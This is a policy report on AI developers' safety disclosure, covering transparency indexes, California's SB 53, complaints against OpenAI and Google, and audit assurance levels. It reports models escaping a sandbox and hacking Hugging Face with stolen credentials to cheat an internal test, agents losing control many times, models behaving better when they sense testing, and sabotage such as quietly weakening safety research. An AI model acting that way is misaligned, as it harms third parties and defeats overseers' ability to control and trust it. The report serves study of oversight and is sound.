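Changes in 2025 are harder to measure because so few indicators stayed the same. But Wan and colleagues also compared what companies wrote on the same subjects in 2024 and 2025, and found drops in disclosure that stricter marking cannot explain. OpenAI named Microsoft as its supplier of computing power in 2024 but named no supplier in 2025. It had also described in some detail how it caught and banned people who misused GPT-4, but published much less about this for its later model o3. Meta had listed the kinds of behaviour it prohibited in Llama 2, but published neither such a list nor a technical report for Llama 4.

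IBM and Writer, which both sell mainly to businesses, moved in the opposite direction. IBM scored 95, the highest in any edition, and disclosed six things that no other company did. Its answers closely follow the sample answers the researchers sent out, which probably helped its score, but IBM still had to supply the facts.

The 2025 safety results are poor. Twelve of the thirteen companies published tests of what their models can do, but only four (AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI) tested for risks before release and published the results at release. Three published evidence on how well their safeguards work, and none published enough for outsiders to repeat those tests. This is roughly what we would expect from the unravelling argument if buyers care a lot about ability and less about risk. Wan and colleagues add that a company could expose itself to lawsuits by publishing risks.

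### Whether the index caused any disclosure

The best evidence that the index prompted companies to disclose more comes from 2024. *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues, 2024) counted 233 pieces of information that companies made public during the process, or 16.6 per company. These added 14 points to the average score, about two thirds of the rise since 2023. Writer, for example, revealed that it had trained its model on 1,024 specialised chips for 74 days. AI21 Labs published its first model card, a short document describing a model, after the index had already scored that model without one. Some of the new facts first appeared in the reports that companies wrote for the index, so they probably would not have come out at that time without it.

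It is less clear that embarrassment over low scores contributed much to the increase in disclosure. If it had, the eight developers scored in 2023 should have done better in 2024 than the six scored for the first time. They did, but only by about one point. Bommasani and colleagues based this comparison on an earlier study of face recognition. In that study, three companies criticised in a 2017 audit had made their systems considerably fairer a year later, while two companies left out of the audit still had large disparities. Newcomers to the transparency index could read the 2023 results and prepare, so the comparison does not rule out an effect of publicity. But it also fits the simpler explanation that companies disclosed more because they received a detailed form and repeated requests to complete it. Some also said they took part because their customers wanted to understand their products.

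OpenAI's score rose by just one point in 2024, and its only new disclosure was that it had withdrawn an unreliable tool for detecting AI-written text.

A later disclosure, about how companies protect their model weights, matters more for safety. A separate study found that 11 of 16 companies that had promised the White House to protect their weights had published nothing about their security measures by the end of 2024. In the 2025 index, 8 of 13 companies had described their measures, and Wan and colleagues give the index some of the credit for this disclosure. The two figures cover different groups of companies, so comparing them does not show how much disclosure improved.

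The index's influence also seems to have weakened. According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), 74 percent of the companies the researchers contacted agreed to write a report in 2024, but only 30 percent did in 2025. The seven companies that wrote their own reports in 2025 had an average score of 54, while the six that did not averaged 25. The gap is no doubt partly because secretive companies are less willing to write reports, but a company that writes one can also reveal facts that no researcher could find.

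Microsoft took part in 2024 but declined in 2025 and received no score. Declining kept it out of a ranking in which it might have looked bad, whereas under the unravelling argument silence should make a company look worse.

### Why disclosure did not spread further

IBM disclosed almost everything on the list, which should have made buyers suspicious of companies that did not. Yet Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all scored between 31 and 46. Wan and colleagues suggest that these large companies want to avoid a very low rank but gain little from a high one. IBM also competes little with most of them in this market. It put the total cost of its scored model at about $10 million, and customers looking for the most capable model were probably not considering it.

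The reasons companies gave for withholding information fit the argument's conditions fairly well. Many concern the risk, work or expense of disclosure. For 27 of the 100 indicators, Anthropic said the information was proprietary. Google said that figures on computing power, combined with other details, could help competitors work out its methods. Copyright lawsuits make it risky to discuss training data, and large companies need lawyers, engineers and executives to agree before they publish anything. In other cases, the companies did not have the information and would have had to pay to produce it.

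Attentive buyers may lead companies to disclose more. The four companies that sell mainly to businesses averaged 68 in 2025, more than twice the average of the seven that sell to both businesses and consumers. A business that builds on a model takes on some of its risks, so it has more reason to ask questions. Some companies told Bommasani and colleagues that they disclose more to their customers than to the public. This evidence is suggestive but weak, because all four companies also wrote their own reports, which tends to raise scores, and one of them, Amazon, scored only 39.

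A more basic objection is that the index scores companies on what they disclose, whether or not they behave well, so a company that publishes a weak whistleblower policy can score higher than one that treats whistleblowers well and publishes nothing. Bommasani and colleagues accept that companies can game an index like theirs, and that transparency can give the illusion of progress. Lambert and colleagues go further and argue that the original index defined transparency in a way that suits technology companies, when it should mean openness in good faith.

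### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute tries to judge conduct as well as disclosure. Its AI Safety Index uses 37 indicators, and the institute sends companies a survey about matters they rarely publish, such as outside testing and protection for whistleblowers. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute gave these overall grades, which average the judgements of its expert panel:

| Company | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026 |
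|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ |
| OpenAI | C+ | C |
| Google DeepMind | C | C |
| Meta | D | D+ |
| Z.ai | D | D- |
| Alibaba | D- | D- |
| xAI | D | F |
| DeepSeek | D | F |
| Mistral | not graded | F |

Four companies' grades fell and only Meta's rose, which is not what one would expect if the grades were driving a race to the top. Meta's grade rose after it published a more detailed safety framework, but legal deadlines were approaching, and the institute does not attribute this or any other change to its index.

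The institute also lists ways for each company to raise its grade with "relatively modest effort". Some of these are modest, such as publishing a whistleblower policy. But Anthropic's list includes restoring its old promise to pause, which the company is unlikely to do just for a better grade.

Critics could object that the index rewards paperwork. Eighteen of the 37 indicators concern safety frameworks, governance or information sharing, and eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) warns business customers that the scores do not certify how safely a model performs in use. Alibaba's models did better than expected on safety benchmarks, but the company has no published framework and got a D- overall.

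The objection is only partly right, because the panel also graded current harms, where benchmark results count, and plans for controlling much more powerful AI. Anthropic received a B+ for sharing information but only a D+ for those plans, so disclosing more did not earn it good grades everywhere. But the graders rely largely on what companies publish or tell them, and they cannot easily distinguish a company with no safeguards from one that doesn't disclose them. If they mark both down, they at least respond to silence as the attentive buyers in the unravelling argument do. Scoreboards that test the models directly avoid some of this difficulty.

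### Mine-safety records in financial reports

Neither index shows whether publicity makes companies safer. The best evidence comes from American mines, where a change in the law made safety records more prominent without making new information public.

In April 2010, a disaster at the Upper Big Branch mine in West Virginia killed 29 miners. Congress responded by adding a section on mines to the Dodd-Frank Act, a law mainly about banks. The section requires mine owners registered with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) to include their mines' safety records in their financial reports. These records cover serious citations for breaking safety rules, proposed penalties, legal actions and deaths. If inspectors find an imminent danger, the owner usually has to file a separate report within four business days.

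The federal mine inspectorate had been publishing all of this on its website since 2000, but few people visited the site, and it was difficult to work out which company ultimately owned which mine. The owners could have included the records in their financial reports at little cost, and those with good records had an apparent reason to do so. But a search of the reports for 2009 found no owner that had published a comprehensive record. The unravelling argument fails here even though the information was easy to verify, most likely because investors were not paying attention. Owners may also have assumed that investors who cared had already looked it up.

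Christensen, Floyd and colleagues (2017), in *The real effects of mandated information on social responsibility in financial reports*, used the new rule to measure the effect of the extra publicity. The detailed figures come from an earlier version, *The Real Effects of Mandatory Dissemination of Non-Financial Information through Financial Reports* (2016). For citations, the researchers compared 2,726 mines whose owners had to report with 23,533 mines whose owners were not registered with the SEC, from 2002 to 2013. They compared each mine's record before and after the rule took effect, then checked whether the mines covered by the rule improved more. This removes the effect of lasting differences between mines and of any change that affected all mines equally.

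Citations per hour of inspection fell by about 11 percent in the mines covered by the rule, relative to the others, and injuries fell by 13 percent. The fall in injuries is more important because inspectors might have become reluctant to write citations that would end up in a financial report. That would reduce citations without making any mine safer, but it would not reduce injuries. Christensen and colleagues also found no increase in the minor citations that owners did not have to report, which one would expect if inspectors had been downgrading serious ones.

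The disaster itself could have produced the same pattern if it frightened large, registered companies more than small private ones. Christensen and colleagues found that the two groups had followed similar trends from 2000 until the rule, and had responded similarly to a 2006 safety law that applied to all mines and also followed fatal accidents. Matching mines on observable characteristics made little difference to the results. These checks make the alternative explanation a good deal less likely, though they are weaker evidence than a randomised experiment would provide.

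As safety improved, output per hour of work fell in coal mines, where production is easiest to measure. The summary of the 2016 version puts the loss at about 0.9 percent of labour productivity, while its introduction describes extra labour costs equal to about 0.9 percent of revenue. Either way, the owners seem to have accepted slower work in exchange for at least part of the extra safety.

Investors were probably one reason the owners did this. When a company reported an imminent danger, its share price fell by 0.41 percent on average. Mutual funds also cut their holdings in quarters with such reports, and funds that advertise socially responsible investment cut the most. Both reactions were larger when the danger appeared in a financial report as well as on the inspectorate's website. Other possible reasons include shame and the requirement that senior managers certify the reports every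 quarter, which made them look at the safety record.

### What the mines suggest for AI

The study shows that a disclosure rule can work without revealing anything new, which is encouraging for AI. Much of what AI companies publish about safety is in long system cards that investors are unlikely to read. A short, standard summary in a financial report might get more attention. The owners of Google DeepMind and Meta's AI division already file financial reports, and Anthropic has applied to sell shares to the public. The mine owners also responded even though hardly anyone chooses coal by the safety of the mine, so disclosure may do some good where customers will not pay for safety.

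But mines differ from AI companies in ways that probably matter a lot. Injuries in mines are common enough to count, whereas the worst harms from AI might never have happened before. A bad safety record also costs a mine owner money directly, because inspectors can close the mine or fine the owner. In 2011 they levied more than $152 million in fines. An investor who sells after a bad report may be more worried about fines than about miners' safety. Where no regulator punishes a poor safety record, the same report would give investors less reason to react.

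Most importantly, the mine-safety records came from government inspectors rather than mine owners. Inspectors visit every surface mine at least twice a year and every underground mine at least four times, and they apply the same legal rules to all of them. The financial reports gave wider publicity to records that outsiders had already checked and that investors could compare. AI developers mostly choose their own tests and write up their own results, and California's SB 53 also relies largely on documents that developers write. Showing those documents to more investors would not make them more accurate.

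## California's SB 53: disclosure required by law

California's SB 53 requires every large AI developer to write its own safety framework, publish it and follow it. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the law on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. Several of the companies it covers had already followed Anthropic's example and published frameworks voluntarily, so for them the main change was that breaking their framework became illegal.

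### Rules that companies write for themselves

SB 53 applies to companies that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations, including those used in any later training that modifies the model. Most of the duties fall on "large" frontier developers, which, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

The California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025) requires a large developer's framework to describe how the company "approaches" ten subjects, including its thresholds for dangerous capabilities, its safeguards, its use of outside evaluators, the security of its model weights, and the risks from models it uses only internally. The law does not specify where the thresholds should be or how good the safeguards must be, but a company must comply with the framework it publishes.

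Suppose one company writes that outsiders will try to break its safeguards for four weeks before every release, and a rival writes only that it may consult outside experts where appropriate. If both release a model without outside testing, only the first has broken the law.

Companies can also rewrite their frameworks. They must review them at least once a year and, if they make a material change, publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. Nobody has to approve the change or the justification, so a company can still withdraw a promise publicly, even though the law makes it risky to break one secretly.

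The framework only has to cover "catastrophic risk", defined as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, escaping the control of its developer or user, or carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight. The definition excludes harms such as a chatbot giving thousands of people bad medical advice.

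Developers must also publish a transparency report when they release a new frontier model or a substantially modified one. Smaller frontier developers only have to give basic facts, such as the release date and intended uses. Large ones must also summarise the catastrophic-risk assessments they carried out under their framework, the results, and the extent to which outside evaluators were involved. A system card can serve as the report. Companies may redact trade secrets and information that could harm cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but they must describe the kind of information they removed and keep the original for five years.

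The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or about a large developer's compliance with its framework, except for reasonable statements made in good faith. The exception covers only statements, so good faith does not excuse a company that fails to follow its framework.

Only the state's attorney general can sue for penalties, of up to $1 million per violation. Gallagher, in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, thinks this does little to deter such large companies. She puts Anthropic's revenue in the spring of 2026 at nearly $20 billion a year, or about $1 million every 26 minutes. Embarrassment and legal costs may deter companies more than the fine.

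### Reports that go only to the state

Some information goes to California's Office of Emergency Services instead of the public. Frontier developers must report a "critical safety incident" to it within 15 days of discovering it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. There are four kinds of critical safety incident:

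- Somebody steals, alters or gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, and death or injury results.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- A developer loses control of a model, and death or injury results.
- A model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. This does not count if it happens in a test meant to provoke such behaviour.

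All of these except deception require that harm has already occurred. If thieves copy a model's weights and nobody has yet been hurt, the law does not require the developer to report it. The law's chapter on whistleblowers uses a slightly wider definition that also covers a theft causing only property damage.

Large developers must also send the office summaries of any assessments they make of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose. These summaries and the incident reports are exempt from public-records requests, and the office will publish only anonymised totals of incidents, once a year from 2027. In Ding's model of safety warnings, a confidential channel made rivals less likely to speed up in response to public warnings, which gives some support for this secrecy. But the secrecy also prevents customers and investors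 from using the summaries and reports to reward or punish individual companies.

SB 53 also bars developers from punishing "covered employees" for telling the attorney general, federal authorities or certain colleagues about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or about a violation of the law. Large developers must provide an anonymous internal channel for such reports and share them with their officers and directors every quarter.

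SB 53's whistleblower protections apply only to "covered employees", meaning people responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reported that late amendments had narrowed eligibility. Other staff are still protected by California's general whistleblower law if they report violations of SB 53. An engineer outside the safety team who reports a danger that breaks no law has weaker protection. This could happen often, because the companies decide most of the rules.

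Other late amendments made the law harder to update. According to an analysis for the California State Assembly, they removed the attorney general's power to adjust by regulation which developers the law covers. The Department of Technology now recommends changes each year, which take effect only if the Legislature acts on them.

New York's RAISE Act follows the same model. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) groups it with the California and Illinois laws as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. The version Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025 was somewhat stricter than SB 53. Developers have 72 hours to report an incident instead of 15 days, penalties for repeated violations can reach $3 million, and a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services oversees developers. But the companies still write the frameworks they must follow. The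 act doesn't take effect until January 2027, so it provides no evidence yet about how developers respond.

### Separate frameworks for the law

Anthropic supported SB 53. Shortly before the law took effect, it published the Frontier Compliance Framework, which covers cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, sabotage by AI and loss of control. Anthropic said this would be its framework under SB 53, while its Responsible Scaling Policy would remain voluntary. It also praised the law for preventing companies from quietly abandoning their commitments as competition intensified.

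Eight weeks after the law took effect, Anthropic openly removed the promise to pause from its Responsible Scaling Policy. SB 53 had no bearing on the decision because the promise was in the voluntary document.

Gallagher, who writes for a watchdog called the Midas Project, sees the separation as a way to minimise legal commitments. She describes the compliance framework as significantly thinner than the Responsible Scaling Policy, with risk tiers but no binding safeguards for them. This is a fair concern, though the separation probably made little difference to the promise to pause. If the Responsible Scaling Policy had been the legal document, Anthropic could still have removed the promise as long as it published the new version and its reasons, which it did anyway.

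OpenAI took the same approach in May 2026 with its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it says is both its framework under the California law and its public summary for the European Union's code of practice. OpenAI described the new document as focused on specific regulatory obligations. It keeps its older Preparedness Framework for its own approach to severe risks, including where its practices go beyond the law.

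The two documents differ in ways that matter for enforcement:

| | Preparedness Framework | Frontier Governance Framework |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | OpenAI's own approach to severe risks | Compliance with California and EU rules |
| Capability levels | Include High and Critical | Tiers 1 to 3 |
| Loss of control | No such category, according to the Midas Project | A category with its own tiers, partly "exploratory" |
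| What a level triggers | Specified safeguards; the Midas Project and OpenAI dispute when some apply | No particular safeguard |

The tiers are fairly concrete. For example, a model reaches the top tier for cyber offence if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help. The consequences of reaching a tier are much less concrete. OpenAI says it will adapt its safeguards "as appropriate" and will not deploy a model unless the remaining risk is within "acceptable levels", but it gives no number for those levels. It "may" ask outside experts for their views. The framework covers models that OpenAI has released and, "in some cases", models it uses internally.

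### The Midas Project's complaints

The Midas Project made the first prominent accusation under SB 53 in February 2026, before OpenAI had published its new framework. The accusation concerned GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model OpenAI had released a few days earlier. OpenAI said in the system card, *GPT-5.3-Codex*, that it had no definitive evidence that the model had reached the High level for cybersecurity, but was treating it as High and activating the associated safeguards.

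OpenAI's Preparedness Framework required safeguards against misalignment, meaning behaviour that conflicts with the developer's intentions, such as deception, sabotage of safety research or hiding abilities. The Midas Project argued that these safeguards were missing, so OpenAI had broken its own framework and therefore the law.

OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied, Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*. It called the wording of its framework "ambiguous" and said the extra safeguards were necessary only if a model also had long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. OpenAI said its tests and internal experts had found no such autonomy in GPT-5.3-Codex, but conceded that it had no definitive way to measure this and relied on proxy tests.

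Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode read the documents and did not find them ambiguous. According to Gallagher, neither did Mowshowitz or Adler. OpenAI explained its interpretation in the system card, so it was not hiding what it had done. But it published this explanation with the model, when it could have amended the framework first, which SB 53 makes easy. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, called the alleged violation "especially embarrassing" because the law requires so little. The attorney general's office would not say whether it was investigating.

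The second complaint came in September and concerned the new Frontier Governance Framework. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*, reported that OpenAI had not published risk tiers for any of its three major releases since May: the GPT-5.6 preview, the full GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra. The Midas Project counted at least three violations.

OpenAI again said it was confident that it was complying. It said the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach, and that the new document explained how its practices fitted specific legal requirements. It had also published detailed assessments under the Preparedness Framework. In the system card for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI (2026) rated the model Critical for cybersecurity, the highest rating.

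This answer works fairly well for cybersecurity, because readers learned how dangerous OpenAI thought the model was, though under a different label. It works less well for loss of control, which the Midas Project says the Preparedness Framework does not cover. OpenAI's legal framework says the company currently estimates the severity and probability of harm from loss of control. If OpenAI did so for these models, SB 53 required it to publish a summary of the results. If it did not, it may not have followed its legal framework.

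OpenAI could argue in its defense that it promised to use the tiers only "where appropriate and practicable" and never clearly promised to publish a tier for every model. A court might accept this, in which case vague drafting would have protected OpenAI from a complaint about one of the law's most basic requirements.

The Midas Project has made a similar complaint about Google. On 12 February 2026, Google updated the "Deep Think" mode of its Gemini 3 model. Gallagher reports that the updated mode scored 84.6 percent on a difficult reasoning test, against 31.1 percent for Gemini 3 Pro. In its framework, Google promises new evaluations when an update brings meaningful new capabilities. Google first said that its evaluations of the older model applied, then later said it had done additional ones. A week after the update, it released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card. Gallagher suspects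 that Deep Think had already been running on this new model. If she is right, Google's transparency report may have been a week late, but the evidence is circumstantial.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, two models that OpenAI was testing escaped from a sandbox, an isolated test environment. They reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source AI models. The models used stolen credentials and a previously unknown vulnerability, according to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026). They were reportedly looking for information that would help them cheat on an internal test, according to *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026).

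Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has* (2026) reported that experts quickly questioned whether OpenAI had followed its own rules and properly implemented its safeguards against misalignment for models in large-scale internal use. The Midas Project's February complaint had concerned the same type of safeguard.

OpenAI announced the attack on 21 July, although California's law apparently did not require it to. Pho (2026), in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reports that the state said the incident did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold. Nobody died or suffered physical injury, and the damage was presumably far below $1 billion. The clause on deception comes closest to applying, because the models escaped OpenAI's controls and, as far as anyone has reported, OpenAI was not deliberately testing for escape. But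 the clause applies only if the model also deceived its developer in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk, and lawyers could dispute whether it did either.

SB 53's other disclosure duties did not help much either. OpenAI had not released the models, so it did not have to publish a transparency report about them. It did have to send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, but these summaries are confidential and give no immediate notice of an attack.

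Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, told Pho that leaving such incidents out was a mistake. He had also written SB 1047, an earlier and broader bill that Newsom vetoed, and he thought the governor should have signed it.

The incident is also some evidence that disclosure can spread between companies even when the law doesn't require it. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar breakouts days after OpenAI did. OpenAI's disclosure may have made it easier or more urgent for its rivals to disclose theirs. However, OpenAI could not have counted on keeping the attack secret, because Hugging Face knew about it. If the first victim had not noticed, all three companies might have said nothing for much longer.

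### OpenAI asks for a stricter law

On 21 August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, which it had lobbied against the year before. Constantin describes OpenAI as the first major AI company to call for changes to the law. The company wanted developers to monitor models for serious incidents during training and evaluation, and to strengthen their cybersecurity throughout development.

OpenAI proposed defining a serious incident narrowly, as model conduct capable of getting past another organisation's security and compromising its confidential information. This would cover the attack on Hugging Face but not agents taking over OpenAI's own systems, which California later alleged had also happened. OpenAI's request for stronger internal security might help to prevent such takeovers, though.

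A company that has already paid for a safeguard has good reason to want its rivals to pay for it too. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that OpenAI complained of "great cost and delays to frontier research" from its new security measures. Darren Kimura, who runs the AI company AI Squared, told Fortune that such rules could protect established companies from newer ones by raising costs, though he added that the rules might still be necessary. His concern would be stronger if California extended the duties to small companies, but under the current revenue threshold the rules would mostly bind OpenAI's largest competitors. A common minimum should work this way, since no large developer could gain an advantage by skipping the monitoring.

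OpenAI asked for the stricter rule after its own models had caused an incident and it had already begun to face the consequences. Whatever its motives, the request is therefore only weak evidence that competition makes companies seek stronger rules before an incident.

### California's lawsuit

On 16 November, California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI in San Francisco. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that the attack on Hugging Face lasted about two and a half days and involved hundreds of AI agents. He says OpenAI missed or ignored signs in the preceding weeks that its agents had escaped, and learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it days later. He also alleges that OpenAI's agents attacked other targets, including foreign government databases of health information.

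On the first page of the suit, Bonta cites California's Unfair Competition Law and a section of the Civil Code on public nuisances. His introduction does not mention SB 53, and the suit does not rest mainly on it. SB 53 could still be part of the case, because the Unfair Competition Law forbids "unlawful" business practices as well as unfair and fraudulent ones. The state can therefore support a claim under that law with a violation of another statute, such as SB 53.

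The older laws also allow broader remedies. SB 53 provides for a capped penalty, but Boone reports that Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up profits from the allegedly risky ones. The Legislature made this possible by stating that companies' duties under SB 53 are in addition to those under other laws.

One of Bonta's main allegations closely resembles a violation of SB 53. He says OpenAI failed to comply with its internal policies and misled the public about its monitoring and sandboxes. Two months before the attack, OpenAI wrote in its Frontier Governance Framework that "model execution is sandboxed, with restricted egress by default", meaning its models run in isolation with limited access to outside networks. OpenAI could argue that the sentence was true and the sandbox failed. If OpenAI knew the sandbox was inadequate, as Bonta alleges, the sentence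 looks more like a misleading statement, which SB 53 forbids.

The suit also suggests that a separate compliance framework gives a company only limited protection. Bonta relies on what OpenAI told users and the public generally, so a promise in a voluntary policy or blog post may also count against the company.

OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri told Boone that the suit appeared to single out OpenAI for a problem that every major AI company had identified. He said the company had published detailed technical and independent reports since the attack and strengthened its safeguards. A court has not yet decided whether Bonta is right.

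### How much the state can verify

Bonta says OpenAI admitted to his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. If so, the number came out through an investigation rather than routine disclosure. He complains that OpenAI refused to give details of all the incidents and answered his subpoenas mostly with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with his office.

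This is a problem for the theory behind SB 53. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, sets out that theory. Because AI changes quickly, governments that regulate too early may lock in bad rules, but if they wait for evidence, people may be harmed in the meantime. SB 53 is meant to produce that evidence. It relies on companies to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, while government bodies check their claims.

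Ziosi and colleagues treat the law as a first step and discuss at length how officials implement it. California still has to decide which companies the rules should cover, how detailed frameworks should be, and how to sort information about incidents. They also say the state will need a stronger system for evaluating models and enough information about serious incidents. Some of the people involved now have an interest in the outcome. One author has since joined Anthropic, an adviser has joined OpenAI, and another author now works for the Office of Emergency Services, which receives the reports. However, people trying to protect the companies would be unlikely to call for more verification, as this paper does.

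So far, SB 53 relies more on trust than on verification. It does not require an outside audit, as a later Illinois law does, and it does not provide for inspections of test logs. The attorney general can investigate after something goes wrong, as Bonta did, but needs a reason for suspicion. American mine inspectors, by contrast, make regular visits whether or not anyone has complained.

### Vaguer promises or better conduct?

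Gallagher predicts that a law binding companies to their own words will lead them to choose words that are easier to satisfy. Anthropic predicted the opposite when it announced its compliance framework, saying that the law would stop companies from quietly abandoning their commitments. This implies that their conduct should match their words more closely.

OpenAI's two frameworks provide the most direct evidence about wording. In February, the Midas Project could point to a specific safeguard that the Preparedness Framework seemed to require at a specific level. In the legal framework that OpenAI published three months later, no level triggers a specific safeguard, which is consistent with Gallagher's prediction.

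But there are other explanations for the difference. OpenAI had to fit the new document to European as well as Californian rules, and the document covers loss of control, which the older framework does not. OpenAI also kept the older framework. Google DeepMind and xAI had both already weakened their promises in 2025, before SB 53 took effect. SB 53 did not cover the voluntary promise that Anthropic retreated from in 2026, so liability under that law can hardly explain the retreat, though competition probably can.

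Precise wording makes broken promises easier to spot. In August 2025, before the law took effect, xAI published a rule that it would not deploy a model that lied more than 50 percent of the time on a test called MASK. Gallagher reports that a week later xAI released a model that scored 71.9 percent, and argued that the rule did not apply because the model was for coding. A later model scored 49 percent, just under the limit. Lawyers who have studied this episode might well advise a company against putting numbers in a binding framework.

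The evidence that conduct has improved is weaker still. Assigning each model a tier would have taken OpenAI little effort compared with safety testing, yet it published no tiers for three releases in a row. It followed its voluntary framework more visibly than its legally required one. It announced that Astra had reached the Critical level, and Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that it paused some internal work on the model until it had stronger security. The pause was a sacrifice for safety, but it came within weeks of the attack on Hugging Face, which could explain it even without SB 53.

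This evidence is not a proper test of the law. Christensen and colleagues could compare mines covered by the new rule with thousands that were not, but SB 53 covered the leading American developers all at once, leaving no similar comparison group. Most of the accusations against those developers also come from one watchdog. On the first year's evidence, Gallagher's prediction has been somewhat more accurate than Anthropic's, mainly because companies placed their more specific promises outside the document the law enforces.

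The policy writer Dean Ball has defended the law's flexibility, arguing that the technology changes too fast for legislators to choose the best standards. Gallagher agrees that legislators should not write technical standards, but she doesn't think the companies should write them either. She also doubts that audits alone would solve the problem. She thinks an auditor would probably find that Anthropic had followed its compliance framework, because Anthropic designed the framework to be easy to follow.

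## Outside reviews that developers have invited

Gallagher imagines an auditor who would check whether Anthropic had followed its own compliance framework. People also use "audit" to mean two different jobs, testing a model and reviewing a company's argument that its models are safe enough. Outsiders have done far more testing and reviewing than compliance checking, mostly because a developer invited them.

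### Three jobs that share a name

An outsider can test a model with little more than access to it. Ordinary customer access is enough to show that the public version will do something dangerous. To find out what the model could do for someone who got past its safeguards, the tester needs a version with the safeguards switched off, which usually only the developer can supply. A test can prove that a model has an ability, but it can't easily prove that the model lacks one, because a more skilled tester might have drawn it out. Models also sometimes recognise that they may be under test, which researchers call evaluation awareness, and they may then behave better than they would in real use.

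Reviewing a risk argument requires more access. Anthropic, for example, argues in long reports that the risk from its models is low. A reviewer needs the full text, including passages missing from the public version, as well as the supporting evidence and staff who will answer questions. The reviewer can then determine whether the conclusion follows from the evidence, but usually has to trust the company about much of that evidence.

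A compliance check needs dated records, such as test logs, release approvals and meeting minutes, and preferably interviews with the people involved. It can establish whether a company did what it promised, but not whether the promise was a good one.

A company can easily pass one of these checks and fail another. Suppose it promises to survey its staff before each release, surveys five of them, and concludes from their answers that its model is harmless. An auditor checking compliance would have to pass the company because it ran the survey it promised, even though anyone reviewing its argument should reject it.

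### The AI Assurance Levels

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed plan for combining the three jobs. It proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), because a three-week audit and a three-year one justify very different amounts of confidence. The costs are the paper's own loose estimates.

| Level | Time and cost | Main access | What the auditor could still miss |
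|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000–$600,000 | Several versions of a model, with filters on or off; a few internal documents | Gaps between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months; $1 million or more | Some access to the model's internals; samples of logs; internal safety documents; interviews across the company | Problems in whatever the auditor did not sample; sophisticated fraud |
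| AAL-3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | Full access to all models, and authority to examine anything | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | All of the above, plus tamper-evident records, hardware checks and unannounced inspections | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of |

At AAL-1, the auditor accepts most of the company's statements without checking them and can report only that they found no obvious problems. At AAL-2, the auditor relies mainly on direct evidence, for example by repeating a sample of the company's tests to check the results. An AAL-3 audit should expose most of what a company tries to hide. An AAL-4 audit should satisfy even someone who assumes the company is trying to cheat, as the United States and China might assume of each other if they agreed on safety rules.

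Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 for frontier AI in general and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. In January 2026, they thought AAL-2 would become feasible by mid-year. They thought AAL-3 could become feasible by early 2027 and AAL-4 by late 2027 at best, and only if large investments began soon.

They also want auditors to examine the whole company, because an accurate audit of one system can miss risks elsewhere. A company might run excellent filters on its public chatbot while its own researchers use a more capable model without them. The attack on Hugging Face involved models that OpenAI had not released, so even a careful audit of OpenAI's public products could have missed the danger.

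Existing practice is at the bottom of this scale. Brundage and colleagues describe AAL-1 as the highest level anyone had reached by the end of 2025. Most evaluators had the same access as ordinary customers, and few looked at how companies make decisions. Some of the paper's contributors work for METR and other organisations that assess AI systems, so they stand to benefit from more auditing, but this also makes their low opinion of current practice more credible.

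### METR's reviews of Anthropic

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) is one of the first reviews that Brundage and colleagues count as AAL-1. Anthropic had argued that its models Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed a very low but not negligible risk of sabotage, meaning actions a model takes on its own that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. For instance, a model might secretly do poor work on safety research or hide flaws in code. Anthropic gave METR redacted and unredacted drafts of its report, and METR agreed with the conclusion.

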